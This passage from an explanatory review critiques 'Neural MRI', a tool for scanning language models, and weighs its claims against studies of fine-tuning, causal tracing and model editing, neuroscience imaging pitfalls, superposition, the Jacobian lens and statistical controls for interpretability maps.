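Jeong calls Gemma's new fragility "iatrogenic", the medical term for harm caused by treatment. This goes further than Jeong's own rules allow. In the earlier simulation, Jeong classified Mistral 7B's behaviour as a disorder, then withdrew the diagnosis, reasoning that an irregular heartbeat on a treadmill does not prove heart disease. Since then, Jeong has counted findings from controlled experiments only as vulnerabilities, unless evidence from deployment also shows that the pattern impairs the model and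 causes harm. Zeroing an internal component is a more artificial stress than the simulation was.

### Vulnerabilities that survive tuning

Two ablations had much larger effects than the rest. Ablating blocks.0.mlp in Llama gave a ΔL of −17.6 in the base model and −17.4 in the tuned one. Ablating blocks.0.attn in Qwen gave −18.3 and −18.1. If the other logits stayed the same, a drop of 17.6 would divide the odds of the original token by about 44 million. Jeong reports that Llama could not produce coherent text without its first MLP.

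Because these effects hardly changed, Jeong calls them "irreducible" and attributes them to the architecture. But Llama and Qwen have different critical components despite having much the same layout. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 also depends far less on its first attention sublayer than the 1.5-billion version does. Training could therefore be at least as important as the architecture. One could test this by training the same architecture several times from different random starting weights and checking whether the critical component is always the same.

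Other researchers have also found that instruction tuning leaves much of a model's internal organisation in place. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) traced factual knowledge in base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". For each layer and token, they patched the hidden state from the true statement into the run on the false one and measured how far this moved the model's answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". For Llama, the resulting maps for the base and instruction-tuned versions correlated at 0.98 to 0.998 across seven datasets.

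These correlations probably overstate the similarity somewhat. Du and colleagues set every value in the lower half of each map's range to zero before comparing the maps, and the shared zeros raise the correlation. Individual cells still differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They also found changes that a map of locations would miss. Copying states from the base model into the tuned model almost always worked, but the reverse often failed, which suggests that tuning had added new ways of representing the facts. The direction that represents refusing a harmful request also differed between the base and tuned models. A scan of the base model might therefore locate the tuned model's facts accurately but predict its refusals poorly.

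Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, asked a similar question about how models handle a prompt that contradicts what they know. They tested Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, two of Jeong's three base models, along with Gemma-3-4B and the tuned versions of all three. The dataset had 764 to 870 prompts per family. Given a short false claim, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball, base models followed the claim in 65–87% of cases and tuned models in only 22–37%. Despite this large change in behaviour, the ten most important attention heads were mostly the same before and after tuning. The team measured this with the Jaccard overlap:

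J = heads on both lists / heads on either list

The scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.82. With lists of ten heads, 0.67 means the two lists share eight (8/12), and 0.82 means they share nine (9/11). The 50 most important connections between heads overlapped less, with scores from 0.39 to 0.61.

Roll and colleagues provide broader evidence, from 2,528 lesions tested with 20 prompts in five models. They compared base and tuned versions in two pairs of models, from the Llama and OLMo families. The tuned versions had 81% fewer symptoms, but the pattern of symptoms across lesions stayed similar, with an average correlation of 0.857. The drop in symptoms suggests that tuning often makes a model more tolerant of damage, as Jeong found in Llama but not in Gemma.

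Fine-tuning can also create new circuits. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) found that they emerged on tasks where fine-tuning improves performance, mostly through changes in the connections between components. The survey of related work in *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) includes cases in which fine-tuning strengthened an existing circuit and one in which training bypassed an ability without removing it. Jeong's account of Gemma is therefore possible, but one prompt is not enough to establish it.

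### Whether the scans predicted the outcome

Jeong claims that a base model's component dominance shows where fine-tuning will fail. Llama, labelled MLP-dominant, is most vulnerable in an MLP, and Qwen, labelled attention-dominant, is most vulnerable in an attention sublayer. Gemma, labelled balanced, has no catastrophic vulnerability among the components tested.

Much of this agreement is built into the method. The dominance labels for Llama and Qwen come from the highest scores in the DTI scan, which already disturbs components and records how much the output changes. The vulnerability test repeats this on the same models, probably with the same prompt, so finding the same component twice suggests that the measurement is repeatable. The result would be stronger if the labels came from something other than a perturbation, such as the activation map. But Qwen's activation map was brightest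 in early MLPs, so a label based on it would have identified the wrong kind of component.

Jeong also does not report writing down a forecast before testing the tuned models. With three models and three patterns, a rule devised afterwards can always fit. For instance, "balanced models degrade, MLP-dominant models improve and attention-dominant models stay the same" fits the results as well as Jeong's principle does, and the data include no second family that could distinguish the two rules. Even a forecast made in advance would have been weak evidence with so few models. Random guessing among three equally likely patterns would get all three models right one time in 27, and randomly guessing "MLP" or "attention" for Llama and Qwen would get both right one time in four.

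A scan of the base model also contains no information about later training. Developers could tune the same base model to write code, follow instructions or refuse more requests, and each kind of tuning could change its robustness differently. Several studies that forecast the effects of training use the training data as well as the model.

One of these is Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's activations as a small number of active features, to forecast how training on mathematics would affect other subjects:

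1. They ran the model on mathematics problems with and without worked examples from the training set in the prompt, and selected the 100 features that changed most.
2. For each other subject, they measured how strongly these features responded to worked examples from that subject. The total was the subject's score.
3. They fine-tuned the model on 817 mathematics problems and compared the scores with the actual changes in performance.

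In one model, 57 of the 100 features selected this way were also among the 100 that changed most in training. Across three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the scores correlated above 0.7 with the performance changes, so they accounted for about half or more of the variation between subjects. The team calculated the scores without using the fine-tuned model, so the predictions could have failed, which makes this a much better test of prediction than Jeong's.

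*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) forecast changes in behaviour from preference data, in which each prompt comes with a preferred and a rejected answer. Its forecasts closely matched the changes after training (R² = 0.9). *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) tried to predict a model's circuits after fine-tuning from its parameters before fine-tuning. It scored each method by how many of the 50 most important nodes matched those of a fully fine-tuned Mistral-7B, and its own method scored highest.

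### Finding a component and changing a model

Jeong also hopes that scans will guide treatment. Neural MRI would locate a fault in a model's weights, and an editing method such as ROME, which overwrites a fact by making a small change to one MLP's weights, would correct it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether causal tracing identifies the best layer to edit.

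They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already knew. For each fact, they traced which layers restored the right answer after they had added noise to the subject. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at different layers and scored each edit:

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

Here p is the probability of the false answer. An edit that raises it from 0.02 to 0.51, for example, scores 0.5.

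The size of a layer's tracing effect was a poor guide to how well edits to that layer worked. The correlation between the two was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Part of the reason may be that ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. However, Hase and colleagues found similar results with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

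They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit to one layer can override what others contribute. Tracing identifies where information travels in the unedited model, which is not necessarily where a change to the weights would work best. If this also holds for newer models, MLP editing might succeed even in a model that recalls facts mainly through attention. The study covered only short factual prompts and two fairly small models, but the result held when the team also scored whether edits carried over to paraphrases of the prompt and left similar subjects unchanged.

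### What would count as a prediction

Jeong states several limits of the tool. Neural MRI cannot measure how a model behaves in deployment, and it does not examine the system prompt, memory files or tools that shape that behaviour. It can detect that instructions change a model's activations but cannot explain how, and each scan captures only one moment. Jeong nevertheless maintains that the tool can predict, comparing it to a cardiac stress test that identifies patients at risk without diagnosing them. Doctors can trust such a test because they have followed many patients to see who later fell ill. Neural MRI would need similar evidence, which researchers could collect with this design:

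1. **Fix the rule.** Publish a formula for component dominance and a rule that turns a scan into a forecast, such as which component will be most critical after tuning and whether robustness will rise, fall or stay the same.
2. **Forecast first.** Scan perhaps ten new base models, with several expected to follow each pattern, and publish the forecasts before anyone tests the tuned versions.
3. **Separate the prompts.** Use one set of prompts for the scans and several hundred different ones for the test, in the format each model normally receives.
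4. **Use graded outcomes.** Measure the change in margin and the KL divergence as well as the top token, and let the model finish its answer.
5. **Compare with simple rules.** One rule would forecast that the base model's most critical component stays the most critical. Another would forecast robustness from the base model's confidence alone.

With three equally likely patterns, random guessing would get seven or more of ten models right about 2% of the time. The simple rules are probably harder to beat than guessing, since tuning often preserves a model's important components. If the scans did no better than those rules, they would not improve the forecast.

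Pandere and colleagues did something similar on a smaller scale. Before running their ablations, they wrote down whether each of six interventions would make each of six models follow the prompt more or less often. All 36 predictions had the right direction. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen late heads had almost no effect, so the results depended on which heads their method selected.

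## Limits of neuroscience methods applied to models

Neuroscientists have spent decades finding out how brain scans can mislead them. Researchers who study language models mostly avoid the errors that come from measuring a living brain from the outside, but they are just as prone to errors in drawing conclusions from their measurements.

### Errors that models avoid

The usual interpretation of brain fMRI assumes that blood flow rises by more than oxygen use when neurons become more active. If flow rises by less, the signal falls even though the neurons are more active. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, illustrate this with an established model of the signal, in which a 23% rise in oxygen use and a rise of only about 5% in blood flow lower the signal by about 1.3%.

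To find out how often the fMRI signal and oxygen use change in opposite directions, researchers scanned 40 healthy volunteers during mental arithmetic and other tasks. They recorded both the ordinary fMRI signal and the quantities needed to estimate oxygen use. In about 40% of the voxels where the signal changed significantly, estimated oxygen use moved in the opposite direction. A Technical University of Munich press release, *Why blood flow is not a reliable indicator* (2025), claimed from this that 40 percent of MRI signals do not correspond to actual brain activity. That claim goes beyond the measurement, because oxygen use is itself only an indirect sign of neural activity.

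Other researchers dispute the figure. *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty* reanalysed the data and found that estimates of oxygen use varied greatly between volunteers. In 77.2% of the voxels, oxygen use did not change significantly. Where it did, it usually rose, whether the fMRI signal had risen or fallen. A reviewer objected that a non-significant result could mean either that oxygen use did not change or that the study was too small to detect a change. *Task-evoked deactivations* also found that glucose use rose in some regions where the fMRI signal was flat or falling. A rise in the signal is therefore probably a fairly good sign of increased metabolism, while a fall is hard to interpret.

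With a language model, nothing like blood flow can reverse the sign of an activation, and no voxel blurs thousands of units together.

Tractography often reconstructs fibre bundles that do not exist, and better scanners would not solve this problem. In *The challenge of mapping the human connectome based on diffusion tractography*, Maier-Hein, Neher and colleagues (2017) simulated a scan of a brain with 25 known bundles and invited research groups to reconstruct them. Twenty groups submitted 96 reconstructions, which on average contained 21 of the 25 real bundles and 88 false ones. More than 80% of the submissions shared some of the same false bundles, so agreement between groups was not good evidence that a bundle was real.

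Two tracking programs then received the true fibre directions at every point, with no noise, and their reconstructions still contained 102 false bundles on average. The direction at every point does not determine the path, because two bundles that cross can produce the same local directions as two that touch and turn away from each other.

A transformer's weights specify every connection exactly, and researchers can block a single connection to see whether the output changes. DONALD-D reintroduces a version of the tractography problem because it infers flow from local differences between hidden states, even though the connections are available.

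### Chance findings in a large map

Scanning a model produces many numbers, and some will look interesting by chance. For example, Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers with two components each, and the prompt "The capital of France is" has six tokens including the beginning-of-sequence token, so a map with one cell per component and token has 28 × 2 × 6 = 336 cells.

A scan of one prompt gives no p-values, so suppose a researcher scans 50 prompts about capitals and 50 about currencies, all six tokens long, and compares the two groups in each of the 336 cells. Even if the topic made no difference, about 336 × 0.05 ≈ 17 cells would pass a test at the 5% level. These false positives would often appear side by side, because neighbouring layers read much the same residual stream, and a cluster is much easier to mistake for a discovery than scattered cells are.

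The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here a cell would need a p-value below 0.05/336 ≈ 0.00015, which keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the reported cells. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies:

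p(k) ≤ 0.05 × k / 336

Here k is the position in the list. For example, the tenth-smallest p-value qualifies if it is below about 0.0015, and the researcher then reports all ten cells.

The best-known warning about tests not corrected for multiple comparisons is a 2009 experiment in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts that they showed the fish photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. An analysis without this correction found voxels whose signal significantly predicted the emotional situations.

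### A dead salmon made of random weights

As an AI counterpart, *The Dead Salmons* uses a neural network with random weights. A random network has learned nothing, so any explanation a method finds for its behaviour is false. The paper feeds 300 film reviews to a randomly initialised BERT and finds many activation patterns that correlate with whether the reviews are positive, at the 5% level. A correction for multiple comparisons would remove these correlations, but it does not remove a second result, that a simple classifier trained on the same activations predicts sentiment better than chance.

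The classifier succeeds because the input already contains information about sentiment. Even random embeddings give each word its own vector, so the average over a review depends on its words, and the classifier can learn that the vector for "terrible" goes with bad reviews. Performance above chance is therefore weak evidence that a trained network has learned anything about sentiment.

The paper proposes comparing the trained network with randomised copies of itself instead of with chance. The researcher applies the same method to B randomised networks and computes:

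p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 randomised networks match or beat the trained one, p = 4/101 ≈ 0.04. Applied to three standard findings, this test had quite different results:

| What the classifier predicts | Trained model against chance | Trained model against 100 randomised copies |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (BERT) | Every layer much better | No layer significantly better |
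| Parts of speech (BERT) | Better | Only middle layers significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of places (Pythia-160M) | Much better, even from the embeddings alone | Final layers significantly better |

In the third test, the randomised copies kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the later blocks. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and passing them through random blocks reduced this to about 38%. The trained blocks improved slightly on the embeddings, so the model learns something about geography beyond what the embeddings contain, though this gain is much smaller than the gain over chance.

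Applying the test to every cell of a map requires a correction for multiple comparisons. With 100 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, far above the Bonferroni threshold for 336 cells, which would take 6,719 networks to reach. An alternative that needs fewer networks is to record only the largest t-value on each randomised network's map and compare every cell of the real map with those maxima. Then 19 randomised networks are enough to reach p = 0.05 for the whole map.

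*The Dead Salmons* regards these corrections as a low bar, because several incompatible explanations may fit a network equally well. Suppose a model copies its input, 0 or 1, into two parts, A and B, and outputs 1 if either part is 1. An explanation that mentions only A predicts every output correctly, and so does one that mentions only B. Both are equally simple, so preferring the simpler one does not help. But if a researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the model outputs 1, and the explanation that mentions only B wrongly predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that mentions only A. A high recovery score for a single component in a causal trace is like finding that A alone is enough.

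### Choosing and testing on the same prompts

A researcher who picks the most responsive unit and reports its response to the prompts used to pick it will overestimate the effect. Suppose 10,000 units respond to two sets of 20 prompts with pure noise. The difference between a unit's two averages has a standard error of √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 0.32 standard deviations. The largest of 10,000 such differences is typically about 3.9 standard errors, or 1.2 standard deviations, which would count as a very large effect in most studies. On new prompts, the same unit would show no difference on average.

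*The Dead Salmons* cites a 2009 study by Vul and colleagues, which found that selecting brain regions and measuring them on the same data had produced spuriously large correlations between brain activity and behaviour. The solution for language models is to select units on one set of prompts and measure them on another, much like the split-half comparison that Kryvosheieva and colleagues used for grammar units.

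A researcher who tries several layers, metrics and baselines and reports the clearest map is also selecting on the data. *The Dead Salmons* mentions an influential brain imaging study in which research groups got different results from the same data and the same question.

### Reverse inference

In neuroscience, reverse inference means concluding from activity in a brain region that a particular mental process took place. Poldrack criticised the practice in 2006 because most brain regions take part in many processes. The more often a region is active when a process is absent, the weaker its activity is as evidence for that process.

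As with brain regions, activity in a model component is weak evidence that the model is performing a particular task if the component is also often active during other tasks. Suppose an MLP activates on 80% of prompts that require factual recall and 40% of other prompts, and that 10% of all prompts require recall. Out of 1,000 prompts, it would activate on 80 recall prompts and 360 others, so only 18% of the prompts that activate it would require recall. If it activated on just 2% of the other prompts, the figure would be 82%.

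Ablating a component on factual prompts alone cannot show that it is specific to factual recall. Llama's first MLP, for example, may be necessary for factual recall only because the model needs it for everything. Jeong's conclusion that Gemma's late layers encode facts also depends on what those layers do on other kinds of prompt.

In a model, researchers can easily measure the missing rates by running thousands of prompts of known types and counting how often each component responds to each type. Neuroscientists have to estimate the rates from whatever experiments others have published.

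### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Even correct statistics may not lead to understanding. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested standard neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. It has 3,510 transistors and powered early home computers such as the Apple I. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip as it started up three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) and treated each transistor switching on as if it were a neuron firing.

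| Method | What it returned | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their wiring | Several "types" of transistor | The chip has one physical type |
| Removing one transistor at a time | 1,565 removals had no effect, 1,560 stopped all three games, and some stopped only one | No transistor is specific to a game |
| Relating each transistor's activity to the brightness of the latest pixel | Strong "tuning" in a small number of transistors | The five examples they show are not directly related to the pixel's brightness |
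| Correlating transistors | Weak correlations between pairs, strong coordination overall, as in brains | The interactions between transistors are very simple |
| Averaging activity over regions, as fMRI does | Region-specific rhythms that look like brain signals | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past helps predict another's future | Some real influences, such as registers affecting the accumulator | In Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers |
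| Reducing all activity to six components | Some components followed the clock and the read-write signal | Both signals are real but explain little about how the chip computes |

None of the methods revealed the chip's organisation, in which transistors form logic gates, gates form adders and registers, and these execute instructions in sequence. Jonas and Kording do not regard the methods as useless, since the wiring diagram made the simulation possible, but they argue that finding structure in data is not the same as understanding a system.

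The removal experiment is most similar to Neural MRI's perturbation tests. A transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong might be part of an adder that the other games don't need when they start. Similarly, a component whose removal changes only "Paris" may perform a general function that this prompt happens to depend on.

Jonas and Kording also explain that the removal experiment was so uninformative because starting a game involves many operations at once. They suggest that removals would have been more meaningful if the chip could have repeated a single operation. Language models are easier to study in this respect, because a researcher can write two prompts that differ by one word. The microprocessor result is therefore a stronger objection to scanning a model on one prompt than to comparing its scans on two carefully matched prompts.

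They recommend testing methods on artificial systems whose workings are known before trusting them on brains. One could test Neural MRI the same way by scanning a small transformer with weights set by hand to follow a known algorithm, then checking whether the scans pointed to the right components.

### Superposition

Maps of a model's parts are most useful when each part does one thing, but units in language models often respond to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because models represent more concepts than they have units and give each concept a direction across many units. *J-Space* (2026), an introduction to recent work on such directions, notes that a single neuron may take part in several apparently unrelated computations.

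A small example shows how this could work. Two units can hold three concepts if their directions point 120 degrees apart:

- France: (1, 0)
- music: (−0.5, 0.87)
- anger: (−0.5, −0.87)

A later part of the model checks for a concept by taking the dot product of the activations with that concept's direction. If only France is present, the scores are 1 for France and −0.5 for the other two, so the model can tell them apart. If France and music are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. If all three are present, the activations cancel and the information is lost. The arrangement works as long as few concepts are active at once.

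Scanning this model's units individually would give a confusing picture. The first unit responds to all three concepts, so a contrast between texts with and without any one of them would select it, and ablating it would damage all three. The model represents France well, but no unit is specific to France.

Superposition matters less for maps of whole layers, since a causal trace can correctly show that a layer carries information about the country without showing which units hold it. But brightness on an activation map cannot show which concepts are present. In the example, France and anger both produce activations of length 1, so they would look identical.

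### Reading directions with the Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) presents the Jacobian lens, a tool that reads directions instead of units. According to Anthropic, the lens matches each word in the vocabulary of its model Claude with an internal pattern that makes the word more likely to appear later in Claude's output.

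The lens is based on a Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a small change in one vector changes another. For each layer l, the researchers average it over 1,000 prompts:

J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

Here h(l, t) is the residual stream at layer l and token t, and h(final, t′) is the stream after the last layer at the same token or a later one. To read a hidden state h, they apply this matrix and then the model's usual final steps:

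lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(l) h))

W is the output matrix and norm is the final normalisation. The picture is still a grid of layers and tokens, but each cell contains a ranked list of words instead of a colour.

The older logit lens leaves out J(l) and applies the output matrix directly to the hidden state. This works poorly in early layers, because a model can change how it represents a concept from layer to layer. Suppose "spider" is the direction (1, 0) in an early layer, later layers turn it into (0, 1), and the output matrix's row for "spider" is (0, 1). The logit lens would give "spider" a score of 0, while the Jacobian lens, which includes the average effect of the later layers, would give it a 1.

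*J-Space* compares the Jacobian lens and the logit lens on Gemma-3-4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The Jacobian lens shows "Spiders" from layer 21, while the logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26. The word is in neither the prompt nor the answer, so the Jacobian lens picks up an intermediate step. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, replacing the spider direction with the ant direction changed the model's answer from 8 legs to 6.

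The researchers also tested whether these directions matter more than the rest of the activation. They asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then swapped its choice for another. Swapping the lens directions put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. They then split each concept's vector into a part built from a few lens directions, which held 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. With both changes scaled to the same size, swapping the small part succeeded in 59% of trials and swapping the remainder in 5%.

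*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gives clear evidence against judging a direction's importance by its size. It proves that a direction the lens selects may account for arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance in the activations. It also shows that the lens, because it averages across contexts, favours directions whose effects are large and consistent. The lens would miss a direction that makes "yes" more likely in half of all contexts and equally less likely in the other half, because those effects would average to zero.

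The lens is also limited to concepts that match a single token, its readings are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers, and it misses whatever a model represents but is not ready to put into words. Interventions with the lens are unreliable too. For example, swapping France for China was meant to change answers about capitals, languages and continents together. Across all such tests, swaps at ordinary strength gave the intended answer in only 76 of 192 trials.

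Neuronpedia offers ready-made lenses for 36 models, including some from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, so anyone scanning one of these models with Neural MRI could check whether a bright region contains concepts relevant to the prompt.

### Levels of explanation

Anthropic's paper also draws on neuroscience, but it uses a theory rather than an instrument. Global workspace theory holds that the brain has a shared space where a small amount of information becomes available for speech, reasoning and control. The researchers derived from this theory the properties that such a space should have in a model, then tested for them. They also note that the comparison fails in places, since a transformer has no clearly separate specialist processors and no feedback loops within a forward pass.

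Researchers who defend borrowing from neuroscience often have this kind of use in mind. Vilas and colleagues (2024) and He and colleagues (2024) argue that cognitive neuroscience offers useful levels of explanation for neural networks. The best-known scheme comes from David Marr and Tomaso Poggio, and Jonas and Kording use it to define what understanding a system means. For the prompt about France, the levels might be:

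- Computational: what problem does the model solve? It returns the capital of a named country.
- Algorithmic: what steps does it take? It might retrieve facts about France and then select the capital.
- Implementation: which parts carry out the steps? Certain MLPs might retrieve the facts, and certain attention heads might move them to the last token.

Activation maps and causal traces mostly provide evidence about implementation, and much of the disappointment with such maps comes from expecting them to reveal the algorithm. Swapping spider for ant does provide evidence about the algorithm, because it shows that the model uses an intermediate answer.

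This is a good reason to keep the concepts of neuroscience, but it does not answer Jonas and Kording's objection. They knew each level of the chip from its engineering, and the neuroscience methods still did not lead them from one level to the next. The scheme helps researchers decide what a scan is evidence for, but they still need experiments that connect the levels.

### Controls for a scan

Most of the statistical errors can be fixed with little compute. *The Dead Salmons* notes that several controls take a single forward pass or less, and that methods applied after training need no retraining. Four of these controls would suit Neural MRI.

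An untrained copy of the model shows which parts of a map come from the architecture. If the activation map of a randomised Gemma also brightens steadily with depth, that pattern is not a sign of healthy training. This control also avoids baseline bias, since no other model has to serve as the healthy baseline. The control needs adapting for causal traces, because a random network has almost no preference between "Paris" and "Warsaw", so the denominator of the recovery score would be close to zero. The researcher could instead compare raw changes in the logits, or randomise only one block of the trained model at a time.

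Shuffling the labels tests whether a contrast is stronger than chance would produce. The researcher repeatedly reassigns the prompts to the two conditions at random, reruns the whole analysis each time, and checks how often the result is at least as strong as the original. This control preserves massive activations and correlations between units, which formulas for p-values often leave out. It cannot reveal confounds. If the prompts about capitals are also longer, the difference in length will make the real labels give a stronger result than the shuffled ones. A single-prompt scan has no labels to shuffle, so Neural MRI would need to scan sets of prompts to use this control.

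To avoid choosing and testing on the same data, the researcher fixes the component, threshold and settings on one set of prompts, then measures the effect on a held-out set. The held-out prompts should differ in wording as well as content, for example "France's capital city is called" instead of "The capital of Germany is". Otherwise a component that responds only to the phrase "The capital of" would also pass the test.

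Ablating random components shows whether ablating the selected one does unusual damage. The random components should match the selected one in type and size and come from similar depths, since removing almost anything from the first block does more harm than removing the same amount from a middle one. With three random draws, the smallest possible rank-based p-value is 1/4, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19. Llama's first MLP is hard to test this way because no other MLP has the same position. A researcher could instead ablate random groups of neurons within it and check whether ablating the MLP affects factual prompts more than prompts that need no facts.
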